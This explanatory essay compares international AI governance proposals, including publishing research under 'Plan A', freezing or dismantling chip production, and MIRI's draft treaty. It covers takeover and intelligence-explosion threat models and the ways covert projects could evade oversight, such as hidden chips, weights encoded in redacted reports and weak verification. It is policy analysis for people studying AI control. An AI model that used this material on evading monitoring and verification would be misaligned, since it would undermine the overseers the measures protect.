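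Companies could also keep an advantage in data, since Plan A would leave large parts of the training data unpublished. If Anson Ho is right that better data accounts for most software progress, companies would still have a strong reason to compete over most of that progress. This would be less of a problem for Plan A than competition over algorithms, because large datasets are harder to leak. But the race would continue after publication, with much of it shifted to data.

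Freeman also argued on the Reserve podcast that talented researchers enjoy solving problems and want other people to know they solved them. He recalled that DeepMind and OpenAI published many of their early advances, and thought they had to allow this to attract good staff. Plan A would combine the rewards of academic publishing with the budgets of very rich companies, so he expected research to go faster unless governments banned particular lines of it.

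The transformer spread and improved quickly because Google published it, which gives his view some support. Plan A would also give many more outsiders access to frontier models. The AI Futures Project hopes they will work on alignment, but the same access would help anyone who wanted to make training more efficient.

Romeo Dean, another of Plan A's authors, largely agreed with Freeman. In the transcript he called Freeman's argument "plausible", though a commenter in the online discussion reported that he had found it "compelling". He also welcomed it as an answer to critics who fear that publication would kill progress. Dean said that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation and that transparency alone can't be trusted to do enough. He added that regulating the pace well would be "extremely hard".

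This is a substantial concession but not a reversal, because the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* already describes incentives as a second layer of defence behind direct regulation.

In the earlier model, a covert project's gain from leaks is the pace of legitimate research, in orders of magnitude, multiplied by the share that leaks. The AI Futures Project guesses that this share is 67% with publication and 47% with guarded facilities that researchers can leave. On those figures, the covert project gains more under publication unless weaker incentives slow research to about 70% (0.47/0.67) of the pace it would otherwise have had. If Freeman is right and publication speeds research up by, say, 20%, the covert project gains about 1.7 times as much as it would with guarded facilities. Nobody has measured the effect of publication on incentives, but a 30% slowdown from that effect alone seems optimistic.

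### Regulating methods that are already public

If regulation has to produce most of the slowdown, publication creates a timing problem. Once an experiment is published, a government can still stop companies from using the method by banning it, but people working on a covert project will already have read about it. The two governments would therefore have to restrict research before it produced results, which means predicting which lines of research will lead to important discoveries. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that there is little reason to expect wise decisions when countries settle such questions by bargaining power.

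A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how regulating software research might fail. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that supposedly makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the data also makes the model smarter, and complain that the paper leaves out too much for them to reconstruct the method. The American regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased models, persuasive models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, a European company and two American ones have probably copied the technique. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow software progress by more than a factor of two.

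Plan A would work slightly better than the story suggests, because regulators would have the company's code and logs as well as its paper. But somebody would still have to notice that a dull-looking dataset mattered, and then persuade several governments to act. In the earlier calculation with 67% leakage, the covert project reached the old frontier in 4.4 years when legitimate software improved sixfold a year. If the commenter is right about the twofold limit, regulators could extend that only to 8.8 years, by halving the rate of progress in orders of magnitude. Cutting the rate to a quarter would extend it to 17.7 years.

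### New methods for old models

Another commenter pointed out that published methods could also strengthen models that anyone can already download. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to do the pre-training, so applying a better post-training method may need only modest hardware.

DeepSeek has already shown that new research can improve an older model. It took a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released months earlier and trained it on R1's outputs. Nobody can recall released weights, so a discovery published in 2033 could improve every open-weight model from before the agreement. Open-weight developers have recently been only a few months behind the frontier, so the last open-weight models released before the agreement might be nearly as good as the best models of that time.

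Plan A would keep newer weights secure, which limits how far such improvements could go but doesn't remove the problem. Regulators would have to consider what each new method could do for an old model as well as for the next one. The commenter who reported Dean's concession took no position on this objection.

### Legal limits on spreading methods

One critic of Plan A proposed almost the opposite policy. Governments would allow only researchers with security clearances to learn advanced AI methods, and would treat passing those methods on as a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones. The critic mainly wanted to slow the whole field and steer it towards designs that are easier to align. The critic accepted that other governments would invest more in their own research if Washington simply kept AI knowledge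 from foreigners, and saw having foreign officials in the laboratories as part of the answer. MIRI has also proposed limits on research, as part of a wider halt.

The critic cited the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and American restrictions on radar and nuclear research as evidence that such limits can last. The Act lets the US government order people to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force, and breaking one can lead to two years in prison. But the government mostly learns of the inventions from patent applications. AI researchers usually publish a paper or keep the method inside their company, so a similar law for AI would need another way of finding discoveries.

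Nuclear secrecy goes further, because the US government treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the explanation together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

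Spies had also given the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Physicists also revealed information by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

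Radar technology did not stay secret for long. Britain tried to keep the cavity magnetron secret because it made powerful, compact radar possible, but German engineers recovered one from a bomber shot down in 1943. Japanese researchers had built a version independently. After the war, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published much of the American wartime research on radar in 28 volumes.

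These cases support the critic's claim that a government can maintain legal restrictions for decades, but they give much less reason to think it can keep a central idea from a capable state. Nuclear secrecy worked best alongside controls on uranium and plutonium. If a new AI method needed little compute, no comparable control would stop someone who learned the method from using it.

The precedents are also poor evidence that secrecy slows a field down. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret in about three years because the American government gave it enormous resources. Secrecy would probably slow AI research if it cut researchers off from each other and they had no way to make up for the loss. But it might slow them very little if the governments let large teams with security clearances share everything among themselves.

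### Finnveden's challenge

In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden asked what would happen once researchers working under joint secrecy found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Officials from both countries would be in the laboratories, so both governments would know the method. Each could run many superintelligent systems in a hidden data centre. The governments could probably also hide more chips than any private group, and they would start with better information.

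The deal would survive only if each government refused to use the method while knowing that the other could be using it secretly. Finnveden thought this was possible, but governments would have to fear AI far more to keep this deal than to keep one that both sides can verify.

For example, suppose a government thinks that losing control of a superintelligence would be four times as bad as controlling one would be good. If nobody could detect an attempt to build one, the government would have an incentive to go ahead unless it put the chance of losing control above 20%. If a rival were certain to detect and stop the attempt, the government would have nothing to gain by trying, even if it put the chance at 1%. If it expected its rival to cheat anyway, it might accept a risk much higher than 20%.

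The critic replied that it would still be better if only two governments had the method than if everyone did, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even in that case. On this view, secrecy is only a way to delay the discovery and its spread in the hope that something else turns up.

Publication doesn't solve Finnveden's problem either, because it would give the same method to both governments and to everyone else. The added danger depends on how much hardware the method needs. Publishing a method that needed 100,000 H100e would add little danger, because few groups besides the two governments could use it secretly. But publishing one that needed only ten would put it within reach of thousands of companies, universities and criminals. So secrecy helps most with methods that need very little hardware, and those are also the methods whose use governments are least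 able to verify in each other.

### Free speech and public judgement

The AI Futures Project replied to the critic that restricting what researchers may tell each other would have some benefits, but would damage public understanding of AI's risks and cause the usual harms of restricting speech. It was open to a stricter policy if there were enough political support and a way to reduce these harms.

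The US Constitution makes it hard for the government to forbid publication in advance. Judges have allowed it only in exceptional circumstances, and most AI papers are much less directly connected to a catastrophe than a bomb design is. Nuclear secrecy also covers a fairly narrow field, while improved training methods are useful for medical research, translation and weather forecasting. A broad ban on teaching them would therefore affect many people with no interest in superintelligence.

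The critic expected little benefit from public debate, arguing that AI's dangers have been clear for twenty years and that more published research won't persuade people who still don't believe in them. That may be true of whether AI is dangerous in general, but regulators have to answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular training run taught a model to hide its reasoning. Evidence in the training logs could settle such questions. If only cleared researchers could read the logs, the public would have to trust a small group whose careers depended on continued access.

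### The options compared

The AI Futures Project describes a system between publication and full secrecy, in which auditors from both governments can see the research and the public gets redacted reports. The strictest version would confine researchers and auditors to sealed sites and bar them from communicating with anyone outside.

| Policy | Share of progress that leaks (AI Futures Project's guess) | Who can look for violations | What a company gains from a discovery |
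|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67% | Both governments and the public | A short head start and public credit |
| Sharing between governments | 47% | Auditors from both governments | An advantage until the method gets out |
| Secrecy in sealed sites | 14% | Auditors on site, who can report very little | The longest advantage |

Sealed sites are the best option for preventing leaks, but they are also the hardest to verify. Even a censored report could contain hidden data, such as an encoded piece of a model's weights, so the auditors could send out almost nothing. Each government would have to trust its own people inside to make judgements that nobody outside could check.

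The leakage column matters more when research moves faster. On the Reserve podcast, Dean put current progress at perhaps tenfold a year, and warned that after five more years at that rate even 0.1% of the world's compute could be very dangerous. The next table shows how much effective compute a covert project that starts with 0.1% would have after five years, as a percentage of the world's total at the start. The calculation assumes that the project gets no new chips, does no research of its own and can fully use leaked methods.

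| Policy | Software improves 10× a year | Half that rate (3.2×) | A quarter of that rate (1.8×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 224% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Sharing between governments | 22% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Secrecy in sealed sites | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

At today's pace of progress, a covert project would have about 450 times as much effective compute if research were published as it would if research were kept in sealed sites. If regulators slow progress to a quarter of that pace, the difference is less than fivefold. Plan A can therefore combine concern about leaks with a policy of publication, because companies would discover little that could help a covert project. But governments should be sure they can slow research before they require companies to publish it. If they required publication first and then failed to slow research, the result would be the one in the top left cell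 of the table, publication at today's pace.

Governments could also publish by default and withhold the occasional method that is unusually powerful and needs little hardware. That would keep most of the public scrutiny Cotra wants. But officials could use the exception to hide other things, and the two governments would be in the position Finnveden described for the withheld methods.

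## The case for limiting compute instead

Plan A would slow software while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing. If the agreement collapsed, everyone holding those chips could use them to race for superintelligence. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes this risk in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* and tentatively prefers the reverse policy, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let software advance slowly.

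### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of existing chips that the rules bar from being used to advance AI capability. Under Plan A, most of these chips would be running approved models, but their owners could switch them to forbidden research fairly quickly. Davidson's main concern is a software intelligence explosion. Plan A would halt AI development just short of one, and if one started anyway, the extra chips would speed it up by running more AI researchers and more of their experiments.

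Davidson starts from the growth in compute that "AI 2040" describes, which multiplies the stock by roughly 100 by the start of 2033 and by roughly 100 again by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all. He then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of G, then

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ G)

A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so the speed-up by 2033 is 5 × 5, or 25. By 2040 it is 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

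These results depend heavily on the factor of 5, because it compounds.

| Speed-up from ten times as much compute | A one-year explosion would last, in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |

In the research model by Whitfill and colleagues, a factor of 5 corresponds to an exponent on experimental compute, λ, of about 0.7. Nobody has measured λ for research done by AI systems.

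Research also takes time that extra chips can't save. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers with more chips can run more experiments that week, but they still have to wait until the end of it to learn from any of them. Suppose a share s of the original year consists of such waiting, and compute speeds up the rest by a factor of k:

time in years = s + (1 − s)/k

If s is 5%, the explosion lasts about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The objection therefore rules out a one-day explosion and makes growth in chips after 2033 matter much less. But 19 days is still very little time for governments to notice and respond.

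How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. The overhang does the most harm if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls that shortage one of the strongest objections to the idea of a software explosion. If the objection is right, ten years of chip production under Plan A could remove the shortage and make an explosion possible.

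The overhang would also be spread among more projects. Over the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would get enough chips and software to attempt a fast explosion. Each government would have to worry about all of them and might be tempted to move first.

A new algorithmic discovery would also be more dangerous in a world with more chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if governments suppress algorithmic progress while building data centres, an easy breakthrough will have a much larger effect than if they had restricted data centres and let algorithms improve.

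### The software overhang

Plan A would also create a software overhang, known methods that nobody is allowed to use, because the Consortium could ban algorithms that companies had already published. A country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

The two overhangs multiply when measured in effective compute. If the banned methods would have added 0.1 OOMs a year to software efficiency, after ten years they would increase it by a factor of 10. Combined with 10,000 times as many chips, they would give the world's developers 100,000 times as much effective compute as they had at the start.

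Davidson thinks a country could gain this software advantage almost instantly. That is probably a little too strong, since a new architecture usually requires training a new model, and methods untested at full scale often need adjustment. But with so many chips, the training wouldn't take long. A covert project wouldn't have to wait for the agreement to collapse, since it could use the banned methods as soon as companies published them.

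Any agreement that lets researchers develop methods but forbids companies from using them will have this problem. Governments can avoid it by banning the research or, as in Davidson's alternative, by letting companies adopt methods about as fast as they are discovered.

### Mutual destruction of data centres

Davidson raised his objection with the AI Futures Project before it published the plan, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* later named his essay among the constructive criticisms. Plan A answers the compute overhang with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival government to keep running. If one country broke the agreement,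 the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a reader who couldn't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada had been chosen as an easy target for American forces. In thezvi's view, this wouldn't be an especially hard part of the plan as long as the economics worked out.

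Davidson has more serious doubts about whether the threat would work. Inspectors would have to recognise a violation quickly and with great confidence, while a powerful state tried to deceive them. If an explosion lasted only weeks, an investigation of several days might use up much of the time available. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to search for weaknesses in the verification system, but admits that the people strengthening the system need to find them too.

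The destruction would also have to be fast. Davidson suggests that countries keep their armed forces away from their own data centres, so that those forces couldn't defend the centres. The arrangement would become more complicated if a third power caught up. Europe, for example, might have some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, and couldn't stop China and Europe if they worked together.

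He worries most about whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages countries from attacking each other, which is the goal. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres, which is the punishment the agreement relies on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also observes that each side could destroy the other's compute only if it was willing to lose its own.

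If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race. Attacking wouldn't improve its chances of winning. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to what they held before the agreement, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. If only the stored chips survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

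China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and much of its robot industry, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild. China would have to expect the same in return. By then these industries would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to putting these industries at risk. The threat would be credible only if both governments stayed convinced, through several changes of leader, that a fast intelligence explosion would be disastrous.

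He suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres without asking anyone if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could be catastrophic. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an automatic system had even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be nearly a 10% chance over ten years that it destroyed most of the physical economy by mistake.

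The threat could still be useful despite these doubts. A government considering a violation couldn't be sure that its rival would hesitate, and even a 30% chance of losing most of its industry might deter it. But if deterrence failed and the rival did hesitate, the whole overhang would remain.

### Slow software progress with fewer chips

Davidson's alternative, a ban on new AI chips and chip factories, would keep the compute overhang at about its 2030 level, so it would be less dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

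Davidson isn't sure whether this would be safer than Plan A overall, partly because he agrees that progress through compute makes it easier to keep AI's reasoning readable. But he argues that somebody will eventually have to learn to align systems with unreadable reasoning. Under Plan A, more capable AI systems would help with that work, but it would be more dangerous if the agreement failed while the work was under way.

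He favours starting with software because it would be easier to change course. If governments found they couldn't make the new designs safe, they could lift the ban and build more chips, though that would take a while. If they started with chips and then found they couldn't rely on mutual destruction, they would have to persuade people to give up extremely valuable data centres and factories.

The weakness in this argument is that leaked software is even harder to take back than chips. Suppose governments tried software-led progress for three years and software efficiency doubled every year. The AI Futures Project guesses that 47% of the gain would leak from guarded facilities that researchers can leave. At that rate, the covert project's software would become about 2.7 times as efficient, and no later change of policy could reverse that. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the permanent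 gain would be about 26-fold. Starting with software therefore keeps the options open only if governments can hold progress to a slow pace.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, whose staff helped produce "AI 2040", suggested a similar policy in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. His "Plan A*" would keep many parts of Plan A, but governments would restrict the supply of chips heavily enough to slow software progress too. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many of the situations he can imagine. A reply listed it among about five plans competitive with Plan A.

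The estimates of software progress given earlier allow a rough check on Habryka's figure. Suppose compute stops growing when AI is one year of unrestricted progress away from superintelligence, and that year would have increased effective compute 15-fold. If software efficiency doubles every 13 months, Forethought's figure for a small fixed scale, software progress alone takes about four years to provide the same increase. It takes about 13 years in the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model in which software gains the same absolute amount every year, starting at threefold growth. If superintelligence is two unrestricted years away, these times become more than eight years and about two centuries.

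Habryka's range is therefore possible, but it depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. It also depends on people continuing to do most of the research, because freezing compute at its 2030 level would not prevent a software intelligence explosion that needed no additional chips.

Davidson's proposal therefore depends on governments regulating the pace of software research, which is the hardest part of Plan A. Researchers would have less compute for experiments, which should make this easier. Forethought considers scale-dependent algorithms moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work well without limits on compute.

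A freeze would also reduce the rewards for staying in the agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would pay every American citizen a yearly dividend tied to compute, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Those figures are extremely optimistic, but even a small part of that growth would give voters a reason to support the deal. A country with a fixed stock of chips would have less to offer them.

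### Keeping software from leaking

Davidson proposes three ways to reduce how much software reaches covert projects. Developers could improve their security, strongly favour methods that need a lot of compute, and design their software and chips for each other so that the software would run badly elsewhere.

Multi-query attention is an example of a method that helps mainly at large scale. A transformer compares words in several ways at once, and normally stores a separate set of intermediate results for each. Multi-query attention makes the comparisons share one set, which saves memory. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the benefit is minimal in small models and much greater in large ones. A covert project that learned of it could use it immediately, but wouldn't gain much if it could run only small models.

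This remedy works better under Plan A than under a freeze on compute. In the earlier example of a scale-dependent method, the saving grew with the cube root of the compute used. A covert project with 1/200 of the legitimate developers' compute would get about 1/6 of their saving. If legitimate compute first grew a hundredfold while the covert project's stayed the same, it would get about 1/27.

Designing software and chips for each other raises a similar difficulty. A covert project would probably have diverted its chips from the ordinary supply before the agreement began, so it would start with much the same hardware as legitimate developers. To move to designs the covert project lacked, those developers would have to replace their chips, which a complete ban on production would prevent. Governments could allow one new chip for each old one that its owner destroyed, but then the factories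 would have to stay open.

Better security doesn't depend on growth in compute, so it is the most useful of the three under a freeze, although governments would have to give up much of the public scrutiny that publication provides.

### Controlling factories and controlling ideas

Many supporters of compute limits trust governments more to control factories than to control ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that chips, factories and lithography machines are physical objects, and said he was much more confident that officials could control those than that they could govern algorithmic progress.

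The concentration of the chip supply chain supports this view. Scher (2025) tentatively estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips. According to MIRI, two or three companies dominate production of the high-speed memory these chips need. China has an emerging supply chain, but inspectors would still have few sites to watch.

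Research is much more spread out than compute. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that the main conferences attract about 70,000 people, and that millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. MIRI hasn't settled on a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict. Inspectors can check whether the number of chips leaving a factory matches the number arriving at data centres, but honest experts could disagree about whether a new way of filtering data is dangerous.

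The gap between the two tasks may be smaller than these numbers suggest. In its post, MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Governments could plausibly keep track of 500 people. But tracking them would help much less once AI systems could do the research, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

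Controls on factories also do little about chips already in circulation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that rapid software progress would quickly make compute-based measures outdated for the leading developers.

Another argument for limiting compute is that it would affect some kinds of research more than others. The critic who wanted to restrict the spread of AI methods thought that the more theoretical work of people such as Steven Byrnes and MIRI's staff needs almost no compute, whereas the large laboratories can't do without it. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the laboratories more than the people he trusts to make AI safe. But it would also slow safety researchers who study large models, and it would do little to stop a dangerous new paradigm that needed few chips, which is the possibility that worries Byrnes most.

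### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Governments could go further and take apart the industry that makes the chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced factories, the lithography machines and the equipment that makes them. The proposal would also disperse the companies' teams so that their expertise was lost.

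The commenter expected that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, similarly estimates that this might take a country a decade or more. That delay would give other governments time to notice and intervene, or to negotiate a new agreement.

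But a smaller legitimate industry would make hidden chips more important. The table assumes that legitimate developers start with 100 million H100e for AI research, that a covert project has 500,000, and that Davidson's rule also holds when compute falls.

| Legitimate compute | Speed of an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapses | Legitimate chips for each hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 100-fold, as under Plan A by 2033 | 25 times as fast | 20,000 |
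| Stays the same | Unchanged | 200 |
| Falls to a hundredth | 25 times slower | 2 |

Having fewer legitimate chips makes a collapse less dangerous, but it also makes a covert project relatively stronger. The AI Futures Project raised this objection but thinks the dismantling proposal might still be at least as good as Plan A.

The commenter reasonably replied that even a very capable AI would need factories and robots to conquer anyone, and in a world without advanced computing or robotics it would have to build them where other countries could see. Under Plan A, a huge stock of chips and robots would already exist if a covert project succeeded. This reply is weaker for dangers that need little industry, such as biological weapons.

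Limiting compute would have an enormous economic cost. The commenter thought it might be no more than twice the stock-market loss under Plan A, since Plan A would also disappoint investors who expect rapid growth. Another participant objected that a century's delay is far worse for investors than a ten-year delay, and that Plan A would allow a lot of growth in the meantime. The commenter then estimated that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as the one caused by limiting compute.

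A pause of several decades also has to be useful. The commenter hoped that the great powers would be as friendly in a hundred years as France and Germany are now, and would then handle AI better. The AI Futures Project's side replied that an agreement is much less beneficial if AI doesn't advance during it and can't do useful work, such as alignment research.

### Restricting both training and research

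MIRI's draft agreement restricts both training and research. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so developers couldn't legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100e in one place (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

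The limits on chips and training work well together for small groups. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. But MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. A project with the equivalent of 500,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about 83 minutes. The limits can restrain legitimate developers, but governments would have to rely on searches, research restrictions and the threat of punishment to stop a large covert project.

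MIRI wants to restrict research because AI could otherwise keep improving through software. If software efficiency triples every year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers impractical and wrong. Software progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A paradigm outside deep learning might reduce the compute needed much further.

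The draft agreement would let inspectors check compliance with part of the research ban by monitoring compute. Developers would submit the code for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would confirm, probably with automatic tools, that it used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This would stop people from testing new ideas at scale on monitored chips, but not from running small experiments or using hidden chips. MIRI takes Barnett's data to mean that its chip limits alone would prevent only about a third of innovations.

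Scher, one of the draft's authors, calls verification of the research ban one of its weak points. MIRI's most concrete suggestion is to place auditors permanently inside companies that used to do AI research, as the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. An auditor could probably tell whether a company's main projects had changed, but would find it much harder to tell whether a few employees were working on new algorithms at home.

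A complete halt would also leave governments uncertain about what a covert project could do. One suggestion is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as they think a covert project has. MIRI's post leaves open whether this is a good idea, because the shadow project might itself produce something dangerous.

The draft doesn't remove the compute overhang, because it would let existing chips stay in use and would track new ones rather than stop their production. MIRI acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly, and says it kept the chips as a compromise between safety and political viability. MIRI wants to stop development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well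 as how they train it. Plan A would stop development much closer to that point.

The main reason to restrict both sources of progress is doubt that more capable AI can help make AI safe. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction thezvi quotes, expects that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and then refuse to stop. He prefers Plan S, the full shutdown, although he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. If Soares is right, the source of progress matters less, because neither chips nor software would produce the alignment research that is supposed to justify the risk.

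### The balance between the United States and China

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China. The United States would go from ten times China's compute before the agreement to less than twice as much in 2040, and publication would give Chinese companies the best American algorithms. If the agreement collapsed and neither country destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is today. If each destroyed the other's, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

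He fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still considers this objection far from decisive, because he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. MIRI's draft adds that an unrestricted race could also concentrate power, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Freezing chips in their current locations would preserve the American lead in compute, but China might then refuse to sign, because it would lose the enforced tie that makes Plan A attractive to it. Destroying the supply chain would instead force both countries to rebuild after a collapse, and China's industrial strength might then matter more than America's earlier lead.

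### What the choice depends on

The AI Futures Project's own estimates seem to support limiting compute, since they put the chance that the deal fails (about 50%) well above the chance that a covert project succeeds undetected (about 10%). But the chance of covert success is low partly because Plan A would hold software back, and it would be higher under a policy of software-led progress.

Suppose the extra chips raise the chance that a collapse ends in disaster by 20 percentage points. If the chance of collapse is 50%, the chips add 10 points to the overall risk of disaster. Software-led progress would then be safer only if leaks and weaker oversight added less than 10 points. Governments would have to compare these two risks, but nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

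| Assumption | Policy it favours if true |
|---|---|
| The agreement is likely to collapse, and governments wouldn't destroy each other's data centres | Limiting compute |
| Most new software would reach covert projects, and inspectors couldn't find those projects | Advancing through compute |
| Large models with readable reasoning are much safer than smaller, more efficient ones | Advancing through compute |
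| Scarce compute would slow software enough without strict control of research | Limiting compute |
| AI systems could accelerate software progress on the chips that already exist | Restricting research as well as compute |
| More capable AI systems can't be trusted to help with alignment | Restricting research as well as compute |
| Governments could keep a strict agreement for several decades | Restricting both, or dismantling the supply chain |
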